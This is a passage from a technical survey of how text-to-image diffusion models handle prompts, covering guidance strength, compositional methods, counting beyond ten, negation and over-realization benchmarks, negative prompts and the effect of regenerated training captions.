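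Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, proved that this distribution gives the best possible exchange between fit to the prompt and closeness to the model's ordinary pictures. They measure the gain in fit, *A*, by the average of log *p*(*c* | *x*), and the cost, *C*, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unguided distribution. Along the best possible curve,

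$$\frac{dC}{dA} = w,$$

so each further gain costs more than the last. Real samplers only approximate this distribution and do worse than the curve allows.

Raising the guidance scale can make pictures less varied. At a scale of 1, pictures from a small FLUX.2 model differed widely in layout, light and pose. At 6.25, a recommended setting for that model, corgis in space all had the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy, but pictures of houses stayed varied up to a scale of 13. *Prompt-aware classifier free guidance for diffusion models* (Zhang and Li, 2025) addresses such differences between prompts by training a small network to choose a scale for each one. Very high scales also cause oversaturated colours.

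Metzer and colleagues measured fit using the model's own estimate and did not count missing objects. Yue and Vance provide direct evidence that guidance cannot correct large counts. When they asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for more than ten objects, it drew the exact number in at most 6.2% of images at every guidance scale they tried.

### A separate prediction for each phrase

Guidance strengthens the whole prompt at once, so a strong phrase can still drown out a weak one. Composable Diffusion, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, splits the prompt into phrases $c_1, \dots, c_n$, predicts the noise for each one and adds the results:

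$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c_i) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big].$$

This method is the same as ordinary guidance when there is only one phrase. For two phrases, such as "a red cube" and "a blue sphere", it applies guidance for each phrase at every step. The encoder processes the phrases separately, so it cannot mix up their colours. The network runs once per phrase and once without text, so two phrases take three runs per step instead of the two in ordinary guidance.

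Liu and colleagues tested the idea on simple computer-drawn scenes. They trained a model to place one object at a given position, then combined its predictions for up to three positions. The model put an object at every requested position in 86.4% of images for one position, 59.2% for two and 31.4% for three. The best earlier method reached 7.3% for three. If errors at each position had been independent, the model would have reached 64% for three, so the predictions still interfered with one another.

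The formula assumes that the phrases are independent given the picture. This is reasonable for objects in different places but poor for relations such as "below" and "behind". Accuracy on scenes described by such relations fell from 60.4% for one relation to 21.8% for two and 2.8% for three. Liu and colleagues also saw hybrids, usually when both objects belonged in the centre. Both predictions then change the same patches, and a creature that is half cat and half dog may partly satisfy each. A single phrase can also go wrong, as when "a bear in a red forest" produced a red bear.

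Later theory is consistent with this pattern. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives conditions under which adding predictions provably produces the right result, and its examples include combining single objects at specified locations. A prompt such as "a cat and a dog" doesn't specify locations, so something else has to separate the animals.

### Anchoring and steering

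AnchorSteer, introduced by Wang, Huang and colleagues in *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), changes both the starting noise and the later steps. To make the anchor, it adjusts an image until it has a high CLIP score for the prompt. The result has roughly the right content but looks unnatural, so the diffusion model refines it over 400 updates. AnchorSteer then adds heavy noise to the refined image and starts generation from there. This relies on a faint trace of the image remaining, so the anchor would not work unchanged in a flow-matching model that starts from pure noise.

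AnchorSteer steers sampling by decoding a preview at every step and using a vision-language model to list what is missing and what doesn't belong. The sampler goes back one step while pushing away from the unwanted content, then denoises again with the missing content added to the prompt. In one example, Stable Diffusion XL began to draw two giraffes for "a horse and a giraffe", and AnchorSteer turned one of them into a horse within the first eight steps.

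The table compares it with other methods on GenEval, all applied to Stable Diffusion XL. Zigzag sampling also steps back and forth but has no judge, and Diffusion DPO retrains the model on human preferences.

| Method | Overall | Two objects | Counting | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL alone | 55.9 | 81.1 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 57.4 | 83.6 | 31.6 | 14.9 |
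| InitNO | 58.5 | 85.1 | 37.8 | 34.7 |
| Zigzag sampling | 58.5 | 85.4 | 40.9 | 8.3 |
| Diffusion DPO | 60.7 | 92.4 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| AnchorSteer | 63.4 | 91.2 | 52.5 | 68.5 |

The anchor alone scored 60.7 and the steering alone 59.9, so both contribute. AnchorSteer also raised the score from 68.3 to 72.5 on HunyuanDiT, a transformer model. Measures of image quality and variety improved slightly on Stable Diffusion XL.

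The main objection to AnchorSteer is that it is slow. Diffusion DPO does slightly better on prompts with two objects and adds no time per image. Plain Stable Diffusion XL could also generate 18 images in the 68.5 seconds AnchorSteer takes to make one, and Wang and colleagues do not compare AnchorSteer with choosing the best of those 18.

### Choosing the best of several images

If each seed has a 0.4 probability of producing a correct picture and attempts are independent, four seeds all fail with probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. At least one of the four pictures is therefore correct with probability 0.87, but a person or an automated checker still has to identify it.

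Attempts with the same prompt are often not independent in this sense, because some prompts are hard from almost any noise. Suppose the 0.4 is an average over equal numbers of easy prompts, with a success rate of 0.75, and hard prompts, with a success rate of 0.05. Four attempts would then produce at least one correct picture for 99.6% of the easy prompts but only 18.5% of the hard ones, or 59% overall. If every failing prompt failed from every seed, extra attempts would not help.

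Large counts seem to be close to that extreme. When Yue and Vance asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 12 to 30 objects, about 4% of the images had the exact number. If attempts were independent, at least one in four would be exact about 15% of the time, but the image selected as the best of four was exact in at most 6.2% of cases. Either the same prompts tended to fail across seeds, or the selection missed some correct images.

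Judge errors also limit the gain from repeated attempts. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct pictures and 20% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first picture it accepts. At a success rate of 0.4, correct pictures make up 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75%, of those accepted. Four attempts then return a correct picture about 70% of the time, compared with 87% for a perfect judge, and even unlimited attempts cannot raise this above 75%. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.05, only 19% of the accepted pictures are correct.

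A system can choose among seeds without fully generating an image from each, because the layout settles early. In a 30-step model, it could run four seeds for ten steps, compare the previews and finish only the best one. That takes 60 steps instead of 120, but the system has to choose from blurrier pictures.

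## Relations, numbers and negation

Trying more seeds can often recover a missing sphere, because most models draw one from at least some starting noise. It tends to help less with words such as "left of", "chasing", "seven" and "without", which don't name anything that could fill a region of the picture. These words can only change how the model draws the things that other words name, such as where a sphere goes, how many spheres there are, or whether there is one at all.

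Attend-and-Excite is little use for negation. If a prompt says "without a lamp", raising the attention to "without" would not remove the lamp, and raising it to "lamp" would make one more likely to appear.

### Swapping the cat and the mouse

In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether pictures change when the meaning of a prompt changes but its words stay the same. Their benchmark, SemVarBench, groups prompts in threes. The first might be "a cat chasing a mouse". The second reorders the same words to change the meaning, as in "a mouse chasing a cat". The third reorders or slightly rewords the first but keeps its meaning, as in "a mouse chased by a cat". The test set has more than 600 such groups, chosen for their difficulty.

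A judge gives each picture up to 0.5 for the right objects and up to 0.5 for the right relations. If $S(T, I)$ is the total for text *T* and picture *I*, the change between two prompts and their pictures is

$$\gamma = |S(T_1, I_2) - S(T_1, I_1)| + |S(T_2, I_2) - S(T_2, I_1)|.$$

The final score, $\kappa$, is $\gamma$ for the two prompts with different meanings minus $\gamma$ for the two with the same meaning. A perfect model's picture of the mouse chasing the cat gets 1 for its own prompt but 0.5 for the original one, because the animals are right and the relation is wrong. Its picture of the cat chasing the mouse gets 1 for the original prompt and 0.5 for the swapped one, so the first $\gamma$ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The reworded prompt has the same meaning as the original, so the second $\gamma$ is 0 and $\kappa$ is 1. A model that always draws the cat chasing the mouse gets a $\kappa$ of 0.

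With GPT-4o as the judge, the two best of 13 models, CogView-3-Plus and Ideogram 2, both scored 0.20. Their average score for matching the text was 0.81, which looks fairly good on its own. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.01 because its pictures changed about as much when the meaning stayed the same (0.33) as when it changed (0.34). The scores depend heavily on the judge, and Ideogram 2 scored only 0.09 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge.

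Relations were the hardest part. Ideogram 2 scored 0.07 on relations, 0.13 on comparisons of attributes and 0.19 on attribute values, though the paper's abstract gives 0.17 to 0.19 for attributes. Many of the models scored above 0.4 on colour. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models were still weak on relations in the GenEval 2 ratings.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a better text encoder would not be enough. The encoders in PixArt (T5) and Kolors (the language model ChatGLM) separated the reordered sentences fairly well, but the pictures did not reflect the difference. The encoders in FLUX.1 separated the sentences less, yet its pictures reflected the difference more. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the models also differ in size and training data. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL gave more direct evidence. Training the denoiser raised its colour score from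 0.08 to 0.18, while training the text encoder raised it to 0.13. Neither helped with direction, for which there were far fewer training examples.

### Tracing "above" through a denoiser

A denoiser can connect a relation word to a region of the picture, even though the word doesn't name an object. Wang and colleagues found this in small models they trained to draw two coloured shapes. In the version that represented each word by a fixed random vector plus its position, they sorted more than 10 million attention maps by the kind of word and the part of the picture involved. One attention head stood out for linking relation words to the first shape in the prompt.

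This head responds at the first step, when the image is still pure noise. For "above", its attention forms a smooth gradient that is strongest at the top of the canvas. For "below and right", the attention map is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". These maps mark the patches where the first shape should go. A second head, which matches patches to shape words, then uses those marks to put the square in the right place.

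Two experiments support this account. When Wang and colleagues cut off the first head's access to the relation words, the accuracy of the arrangement fell from 67% to 33%. Doing the same to other heads made almost no difference. They also fed the first head's output, together with plain position information, directly into the second head. The second head then attended to "square" from the marked places, but hardly did so without the marks. The smallest model they trained developed no such relation head and almost never got the arrangement right.

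The version with T5 takes the arrangement mainly from the vector for the second shape. Wang and colleagues estimated which part of that vector stands for "lower left", subtracted it and added three times the part for "lower right". The shapes moved accordingly and kept their forms and colours. A relation word can therefore control the arrangement even if the denoiser gives the word itself almost no attention.

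It is less clear how far this applies to full-sized models. PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model, achieved more than trivial accuracy on only 8 of 30 object pairs, so there was little success to explain. Blocking words one at a time suggested that the model takes spatial information from both the relation word and the object words. A gradient across the canvas also couldn't fully represent "chasing", which affects the animals' poses as well as their positions.

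### Number words past ten

To draw the right number of objects, a model has to coordinate the whole picture. In November 2026, Yue and Vance tested how number words affect the output of five open models when a prompt asks for more than ten objects. They kept the object and the starting noise fixed and changed only the number. People who had not seen the prompts then counted the objects in 3,088 images.

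The share of exact counts is not very informative for such large numbers, because a model that usually draws close to 25 objects when asked for 25 is almost never exact, and neither is a model that ignores the number. Yue and Vance therefore compared pairs of pictures made from the same noise but with different requested counts, and calculated how often the larger request gave more objects. A model that always follows the number scores 100%, and one that ignores it scores about 50%. For comparison, they simulated a loose estimator, whose counts scatter around the requested number by roughly 30% to 45%.

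| Model | Order, 2 to 8 objects | Order, 12 to 25 objects | Exact count, 12 to 30 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2-klein (4B) | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |
| Simulated loose estimator | 85–92% | 72–80% | 5–7% |

All five models follow small numbers. FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image still follow numbers past ten about as well as the loose estimator, at least up to 25. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stop following the number soon after ten. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium typically drew between four and nine objects for any large number, and FLUX.1-dev drew only one or two when the prompt asked for thirty. These results cover 16 kinds of object with one seed each, so the margins of error are wide. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the 95% interval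 for large numbers runs from 43% to 69%.

Scoring by relative error would not solve the measurement problem. A model that always drew sixteen objects would be off by 27% on average, compared with 38% for the less precise of the two simulated estimators.

In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, replacing one large number in the prompt with another changes the number of objects in the image about as much as changing the seed does, or writing "12" instead of "twelve". The text encoder is probably not the cause. A simple regression on the model's pooled CLIP vector correctly ordered 89% of pairs of large numbers left out of its training data. Large number words also affect the image as early in denoising as small ones do. But nothing Yue and Vance tried, from amplifying the number word to fine-tuning on images with counted objects, made large numbers reliably change the count in the right direction.

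The same model can draw large groups if it starts from an image that already contains the requested number of objects. Yue and Vance cut an object out of one of the model's own pictures, pasted the requested number of copies into a grid, added heavy noise, and ran the last 31 of the model's 40 steps from there. People counted the right number in 59% of these images, compared with 4% when the model had only the prompt. Automatic scores for image quality fell with this method.

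They then asked for a different number of objects from the number in the grid. In three models, the picture kept the grid's number in 50% to 64% of cases, after an allowance for chance, and matched the prompt's number in at most 3.5%. The test favored the grid, because it was added after the steps in which number words have most of their effect. When the prompt named a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium usually repainted most of the grid as that object, so the prompt could still change the kind of object even though it rarely changed the number.

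### Correcting the count during generation

An early remedy was to improve the encoder. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP to distinguish numbers, then trained one Imagen model with the new encoder and another with the original. The model with the new encoder drew the correct number of objects 1.5 to 2 times as often.

CountGen, the method in *Make It Count*, corrects the layout instead. It works with Stable Diffusion XL and handles up to ten objects:

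1. It generates the image halfway and uses the cross-attention map for the object's name to separate the objects from the background.
2. It groups the object patches into individual objects. For this it uses features from one self-attention layer, where two kittens have different features even though both match the word "kitten".
3. If there are too many objects, it removes the smallest from the layout. If there are too few, a small network adds one object at a time and keeps the arrangement, for example by placing a sixth kitten in a row of five.
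4. It generates the picture again and adjusts it so that attention to the object's name falls inside the planned shapes. It also blocks background patches from reading the object patches, which helps to prevent extra kittens elsewhere.

The developers trained the small network on about 10,000 pairs of pictures that Stable Diffusion XL had made from the same seed, with prompts such as "two cats" and "three cats". They kept only pairs in which the second picture contained exactly one more object.

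On 218 prompts for two to ten objects of one kind, people judged the number of objects correct in 48% of CountGen's images, compared with 29% for Stable Diffusion XL. On a second set, built from COCO classes, accuracy rose from 26% to 54%. CountGen also beat DALL-E 3 on both sets. However, its second round of generation takes extra computing time. CountGen might also be hard to extend to larger groups, because its training pairs rely on objects being added to the same layout when the number in the prompt increases. Yue and Vance found that this relationship weakens past ten.

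### Asking for a cup that is not red

The opposite of omission is over-realization, where the model draws something that the prompt mentions but does not ask to see. Negation is the clearest case. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup" on eleven models. An image without a cup fails both prompts, so a model cannot pass by leaving the cup out.

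Accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% for positive prompts to 31.3% for negated ones. A model that ignored "non-red" and picked one of the benchmark's ten colours at random would pass 90% of the time, so mentioning red evidently makes a red cup more likely, even after "non". Accuracy fell by 17 points for materials, but by less than three for "near" and "far from". Across all prompts, 41.5% of the failed requirements failed because the image showed exactly what the prompt ruled out.

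A model that does well on positive prompts can do poorly on negated ones. FLUX.2-dev scored highest of the eleven models on single positive statements, at 76.3%, but reached only 42.6% on negated ones. Janus-Pro-7B scored about 55% on both, which made it the best on negation. It may not actually handle negation better, since a model can satisfy some negated prompts by accident. Elfatairy and colleagues note that a control prompt that doesn't mention the colour would settle the question, but they did not include one.

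In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) paired each negated prompt with a positive version and generated more than 900,000 images. In a human check of two open models, FLUX.2-klein-9B and Qwen-Image-2512, 87.3% of the images from negated prompts still showed the unwanted thing. Cases where the thing appeared for the negated prompt but not for the positive one were very rare. The models therefore seem to ignore negation rather than reverse it.

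Automatic scores suggested that models handle opposites such as "dirty" for "clean" better than words such as "unlit", and handle phrases such as "no streetlights" worst. GPT-Image-1.5 scored about 3.5 times higher than the open models on the same prompts, but still only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. These scores deserve less weight than the human check because, when Gautam and colleagues sorted images into types of failure, the automatic labels agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance.

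### Tigers, dreams and closed drawers

Negation is only one way to mention something without asking to see it. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, tested four with a benchmark called OverReal. Its 698 prompts each have a target, the thing that a model might wrongly draw:

- **Negation** (200 prompts): a bathroom with no horse in it.
- **Thoughts** (75 prompts): a man remembers a toy robot that he lost years ago.
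- **Comparisons** (237 prompts): a coach is as fierce as a tiger.
- **Hidden things** (186 prompts): a toy frog is inside a closed drawer.

The target can sometimes appear legitimately, as when a thought bubble shows the robot or a stylised poster includes the tiger. An image counts as a failure if the target disrupts the scene, as when the coach has a tiger's head, or if it appears without being called for, as when a tiger is on the team's banner. Claude Opus 5 judged the images by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. It agreed with people about whether an image had failed nearly as well as two people agreed with each other.

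The table gives the percentage of images with over-realization, so lower is better. The last column comes from a separate set of prompts that real users wrote.

| System | Negation | Thoughts | Comparisons | Hidden things | All four | Real users' negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2 | 61 | 51 | 69 | 43 | 28 |
| Nano Banana | 12 | 56 | 41 | 95 | 49 | 38 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 8 | 53 | 32 | 83 | 41 | 55 |
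| FLUX.1-dev | 43 | 73 | 39 | 75 | 53 | 70 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34 | 87 | 40 | 78 | 54 | 69 |
| OmniGen2 | 51 | 86 | 45 | 81 | 61 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64 | 84 | 61 | 76 | 68 | 70 |
| Qwen-Image | 64 | 89 | 62 | 89 | 73 | 72 |

The researchers wrote the 498 prompts about thoughts, comparisons and hidden things by hand, and kept each one only if Nano Banana, Gemini's image generator, had failed on it at least once in three attempts. The overall rates of 41% to 73% therefore do not show how often ordinary prompts fail. The filter also probably makes Nano Banana look worse than the other generators on hidden things. The negation prompts came from templates and were not filtered.

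The users' prompts are a fairer test. Huang and colleagues chose 397 of them by wording alone. The average failure rates were 60% for negation, 51% for thoughts, 28% for comparisons and 80% for hidden things. After a person rechecked a sample, the estimates fell to 51%, 42%, 26% and 68%. Only about 2% of a random sample of 10,000 prompts were of these kinds. The closed systems did much worse on real negations than on the templates, perhaps because users mostly ruled out a feature of the main subject, as in "faceless" or "without laces", rather than a separate object.

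Most of the failures on comparisons were harmless details, such as the tiger on the banner, and the target disrupted the scene in only 7% to 28% of images. For hidden things, every system produced a disruptive failure in at least 54% of images. Few of these failures were coincidences, because the target appeared in at most 9% of images when the researchers replaced its name with a blank.

Trying a new seed seldom corrects a negation error. When an open model included an object that the prompt excluded, a second image from the same prompt was correct only 16% of the time.

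Common metrics can give the wrong image a higher score. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of images from the same prompt and model, one with over-realization and one without. The faulty image scored higher in 64% of pairs with CLIPScore, and in 66% and 65% with PickScore and HPSv2, two metrics trained on human preferences. VQAScore was much better on negation, where it scored the correct image higher in 95% of pairs, but it usually scored the faulty one higher for thoughts and comparisons. Developers who select or train models with such metrics may therefore make over-realization worse.

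### Where the word "no" loses its effect

Huang and colleagues also looked for the stage where these failures arise. For each prompt, they wrote a control that asks for the target, for example changing "with no book in sight" to "with a book in sight". They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two versions using only the encoder's vector for "book".

The probe was right 95% to 100% of the time on negation, depending on the encoder, and 81% to 94% of the time on thoughts and comparisons. On hidden things it was right only 53% to 62% of the time, close to guessing. For negation, thoughts and comparisons, the target's vector clearly carries some trace of the words that should keep the target out of the picture. But a probe could succeed by detecting a trace of "no" even if the encoder doesn't represent that a book is missing. A second test partly addresses this doubt. Qwen-Image's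 encoder is a vision-language model that can answer questions, so the researchers asked it whether the target should be visible. It correctly answered no for every negation prompt, yet Qwen-Image drew the target in 64% of the images for those prompts.

The failure must then lie partly in how the denoiser uses the text. In FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image, a target that the prompt only mentioned received 83% to 90% as much attention as the same word in the control. Words such as "no", "imagines" and "hidden" received only 60% to 76% as much attention as ordinary words. Over-realization was also more common when the target received more attention, rising in FLUX.1-dev from 44% at the lowest attention levels to 77% at the highest.

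These measurements fit the idea that the denoiser handles a mention of an object almost like a request for it, but they do not prove it. The denoiser could attend to "book" equally in both prompts and still take different information from it, because the vectors differ. Low attention to "no" is also weak evidence, since the small T5 models drew the right arrangement with almost no attention to the word "above". Nobody has yet shown that changing the attention to "no" removes the book.

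The simplest way to avoid the problem is to keep the unwanted object's name out of the text the denoiser receives. Ideogram's prompt rewriter removed all mention of the object from 95% of the negation prompts, and the open models then failed on at most 11% of images. Qwen's rewriter usually kept the name and stated that the object was absent, which worked much less well. The closed systems also rewrite prompts before generating, so some of their advantage on negation may come from the rewriting.

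### Negative prompts

A user might instead add a sentence such as "No tiger should appear in the image." When Huang and colleagues did this with the prompts about comparisons, the share of images showing the tiger or other target fell from 57% to 8% for GPT-Image-1.5 but rose from 54% to 66% for the five open models.

Many open models offer a workaround, a separate field called the negative prompt. The user writes "a desk" in the main field and "lamp" in the negative one. As *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) explains, the standard method puts the negative prompt *n* where guidance normally uses an empty prompt. With main prompt *p* and guidance scale *s*, the combined prediction is

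$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, n) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, n)\big],$$

which is the same as

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, p) + (s-1)\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, n)\big].$$

The second form shows why a negative prompt works. The sampler starts from the prediction for "a desk" and moves away from the prediction for "lamp". The model only needs to have learned what a lamp looks like, because the subtraction replaces the word "without". At a guidance scale of 1, the negative prompt has no effect. The method takes no extra time when the model already uses guidance, but a fast model that skips the second prediction can't use a negative prompt this way.

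Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, argue that a constant scale can give poor results or fail completely, because the right strength depends on the denoising step and the current state of the image. Their method estimates during generation how likely the unwanted content is and adjusts the strength to match. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) warns that a negative prompt can distort the structure of the image if it acts too early, and recommends using it in the middle of the process.

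Other methods suppress the unwanted object inside the model, which often lowers image quality. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) tested two of them, SupEOT and NAG, on 480 prompts with words such as "without" and "no". Both made the models follow negation better, but neither kept image quality consistently high. The paper's own method, DeRO, improved both negation and image quality on several models, including FLUX.1.

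A negative prompt also requires the user to know what to exclude. This is easy for "a desk without a lamp", but someone who writes that a student's attention drifted like a leaf may not expect the image to show leaves blowing past the window. Hidden objects are harder still, because a user who describes a toy frog in a closed drawer may want the frog to be part of the scene but out of sight.

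## What training images and captions teach

To learn how words like "behind" and "without" should affect a picture, a model needs training images whose captions contain them. Stable Diffusion's training captions came from alt text, the descriptions people attach to images on web pages. Alt text often leaves out most of what a picture shows and sometimes mentions things the picture doesn't show.

### What web captions get wrong

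*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023), the DALL-E 3 paper, reports that people who write captions usually omit background objects (such as the sink in a kitchen), the number and position of objects, ordinary colours and sizes, and any visible text. One of its examples is a picture of an iron on a quilt with the alt text "is he finished...just about!" *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) shows a picture of Indian food and a glass of wine with the alt text "Black Bedroom Furniture Sets. Home Design Ideas".

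If a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere but its caption is "wooden toys", the model learns nothing from the pair about the word "sphere" or which colour belongs to which object. A caption that mentions an absent object does more direct harm, because it teaches the model to leave out objects mentioned in the prompt. If a fifth of the training pictures with "lamp" in their captions contain no lamp, a model that learned this data perfectly would leave out the lamp in a fifth of the pictures it generated from those captions, though guidance might lower that share.

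In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) estimated how often captions and pictures disagree. They searched the captions and pictures in five datasets for 4,029 concepts, using a model to tag what the pictures showed. They counted a pair as misaligned if the caption and picture had no concept in common. By this measure, 5% of pairs were misaligned in LAION-400M, 14% in LAION-Aesthetics and 36% in YFCC-15M, a collection from the photo site Flickr. If a picture showed a cube and a sphere, a caption that named only the cube would still pass this test, so partial omissions must be much more common.

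False captions may harm a model more than incomplete ones. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) trained image models on captions from three captioning systems. BLIP2's captions contained about a third as much information as uform's but were more accurate, and the model trained on them was better at combining objects and attributes. The systems' captions also differ in style, so accuracy may not be the only reason.

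### Writing the captions again

Segalis and colleagues tested whether better captions would fix these problems. Their method, RECAP, has three steps:

1. People wrote one short and one detailed caption for each of 100 images, and the researchers fine-tuned PaLI, a captioning model, on them.
2. PaLI wrote new captions for 10 million images from Stable Diffusion's training data.
3. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for another 250,000 steps on those images, with a half-and-half mixture of short and long captions.

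For comparison, they trained a copy on the same images with the original alt text for the same number of steps. The table shows automatic scores on COCO captions. Higher is better except for the counting error.

| Measure | SD 1.4 | More training on alt text | Short new captions | Long new captions | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested objects detected (%) | 80.8 | 80.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
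| Position score | 57.6 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| Counting error | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

Extra training on alt text changed almost nothing, so the gains came from the new captions. The detector found only 91.2% of the objects in real photographs, so RECAP closed about half the gap between Stable Diffusion's score and the best score this test allows.

The long captions, which averaged 21 words, raised the share of detected objects by more than five percentage points, compared with only about one point for the short captions, which averaged six words. The short captions were much easier to read than alt text, so detail seems to matter more than natural phrasing.

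Segalis and colleagues also trained parts of the model separately on the mixed captions. The share of detected objects reached 84.0% when they updated only the denoiser, 82.0% when they updated only the text encoder, and 86.2% when they updated both. Poor captions had apparently affected both parts, but the denoiser more than the text encoder.

Human raters accepted 48% of RECAP's images for COCO prompts, compared with 29% for the original model and 33% for the copy trained on alt text. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, they accepted only 22% of RECAP's images, compared with 16% for the original model and 13% for the alt-text copy. The raters also rejected images that were badly deformed, and the RECAP model that produced these images had trained for a million steps, four times as long as the one in the table.

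### DALL-E 3 and its captioner

Betker and colleagues tested the same idea by training three identical image models from scratch on the same images. One was trained with web captions, one with 95% short generated captions and one with 95% long generated captions. Each trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 2,048 images. With web captions as prompts, the two models trained on generated captions had slightly higher CLIP scores than the one trained on web captions. Their lead was much larger with long generated captions as prompts, but that test favours them because the prompts came from the same captioner as their training captions.

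OpenAI also compared different proportions of generated and web captions. The model with 65% generated captions did so badly that OpenAI stopped its training early, and of the others, the model with 95% did better than those with 90% or 80%. DALL-E 3 used 95% generated captions. The other 5% were web captions, included to keep the model from depending on the captioner's quirks, such as starting every caption with "a". A model trained on long descriptions works best with long prompts, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand what users typed.

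On DrawBench, a version of GPT-4 that reads images judged 70% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct, compared with 49% for DALL-E 2 and 47% for Stable Diffusion XL. On T2I-CompBench, DALL-E 3 scored 81.1 for colour, compared with 59.2 for DALL-E 2 and 61.9 for Stable Diffusion XL. Betker and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to the captions, because DALL-E 3 was also larger and had many other improvements.

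DALL-E 3 had faults similar to its captioner's. The captioner was unreliable at describing where objects were, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "underneath". The captioner also invented species names for drawings of plants, and DALL-E 3 had trouble drawing a particular species on request. One would expect these similarities if DALL-E 3 learned from the captioner's mistakes, but they don't come from controlled tests.

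### Captions about position

In *Getting it Right*, Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024) tried to directly correct models' weakness with positions. They first counted spatial words in existing captions. "Left" appeared in 0.27% of the LAION captions they examined, "behind" in 0.11% and "below" in 0.05%. "Left" was even rarer in COCO's human-written captions, at 0.16%.

They then had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe the spatial relationships in about six million images. The captions in the resulting dataset, SPRIGHT, contain roughly three spatial phrases each. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only 13,500 images, using an ordinary caption half the time and a SPRIGHT caption the other half. The model's spatial score on T2I-CompBench rose from 0.151 to 0.184. Omissions also fell. On VISOR, a benchmark of spatial prompts, the share of images with the requested objects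 rose from 48% to 54%.

In a separate comparison, the score was highest with 50% spatial captions, at 0.178, compared with 0.154 at 25%, 0.161 at 75% and 0.140 at 100%. The model trained only on spatial captions failed to draw some of the objects in the prompt. DALL-E 3 could use 95% generated captions, probably because its captions described the whole picture instead of focusing on one aspect.

Fine-tuning on crowded pictures helped even more. When Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned the model on just 444 images with more than 18 objects each, the spatial score reached 0.213, and 61% of the VISOR images had the requested objects. Fine-tuning on the same number of images with fewer than six objects each gave a spatial score of 0.131, lower than the unmodified model's. This suggests a model learns to draw several things at once partly by seeing pictures with many things in them. But the two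 sets of images may also differ in other ways, such as the source of the photographs.

Other tests gave smaller gains. On GenEval, the score of the model trained on the 444 images rose from 0.51 to 0.59 for two objects but only from 0.07 to 0.11 for position, and its score for giving two objects their own colours fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Chatterjee and colleagues also tried replacing some phrases with negated ones, such as "not to the left of" for "to the right of". The spatial score on negated prompts rose only from 0.066 to 0.069.

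LLaVA, which wrote the new captions, rated 84% of their spatial statements correct, but people who checked individual sentences accepted only 66%. The diffusion model trained on them improved anyway, so captions that are wrong a third of the time can be better than captions that almost never mention position. More accurate captions would presumably have helped more.

### What later models adopted

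Generated captions soon became common, but developers disagreed about how many original captions to keep. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that PixArt-α replaced all of them. The paper's own experiments chose between original and generated captions at random and found that images matched their prompts better. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) also used equal shares of original and generated captions, and its model with 600 million parameters scored higher on TIFA than one trained on original captions alone.

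Recent developers also vary caption length. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing a generated caption 80% of the time when an original one is also available, then picking a short, medium or long version with equal probability. *i1* (2026) reports that several captions per image worked better than one, especially when there were few images.

*i1* also corrected false captions caused by cropping. Developers often crop training images to a square. If the captioner is given the full image, it may describe a lamp that the crop then removes, and the model learns from a caption that doesn't match the picture. Cropping before captioning improved the results.

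Developers are also still changing what captions contain. The structured captions that improved Qwen-Image list each object with its attributes and position, details that Betker and colleagues found missing from web captions.

### Rare objects

Better captions can't teach a model about objects that hardly ever appear in its training images. Udandarao and colleagues compared the performance of 24 image generators on different concepts with how often each concept appeared in LAION-Aesthetics. They counted an example only if the concept was in both the caption and the picture. On average, performance followed

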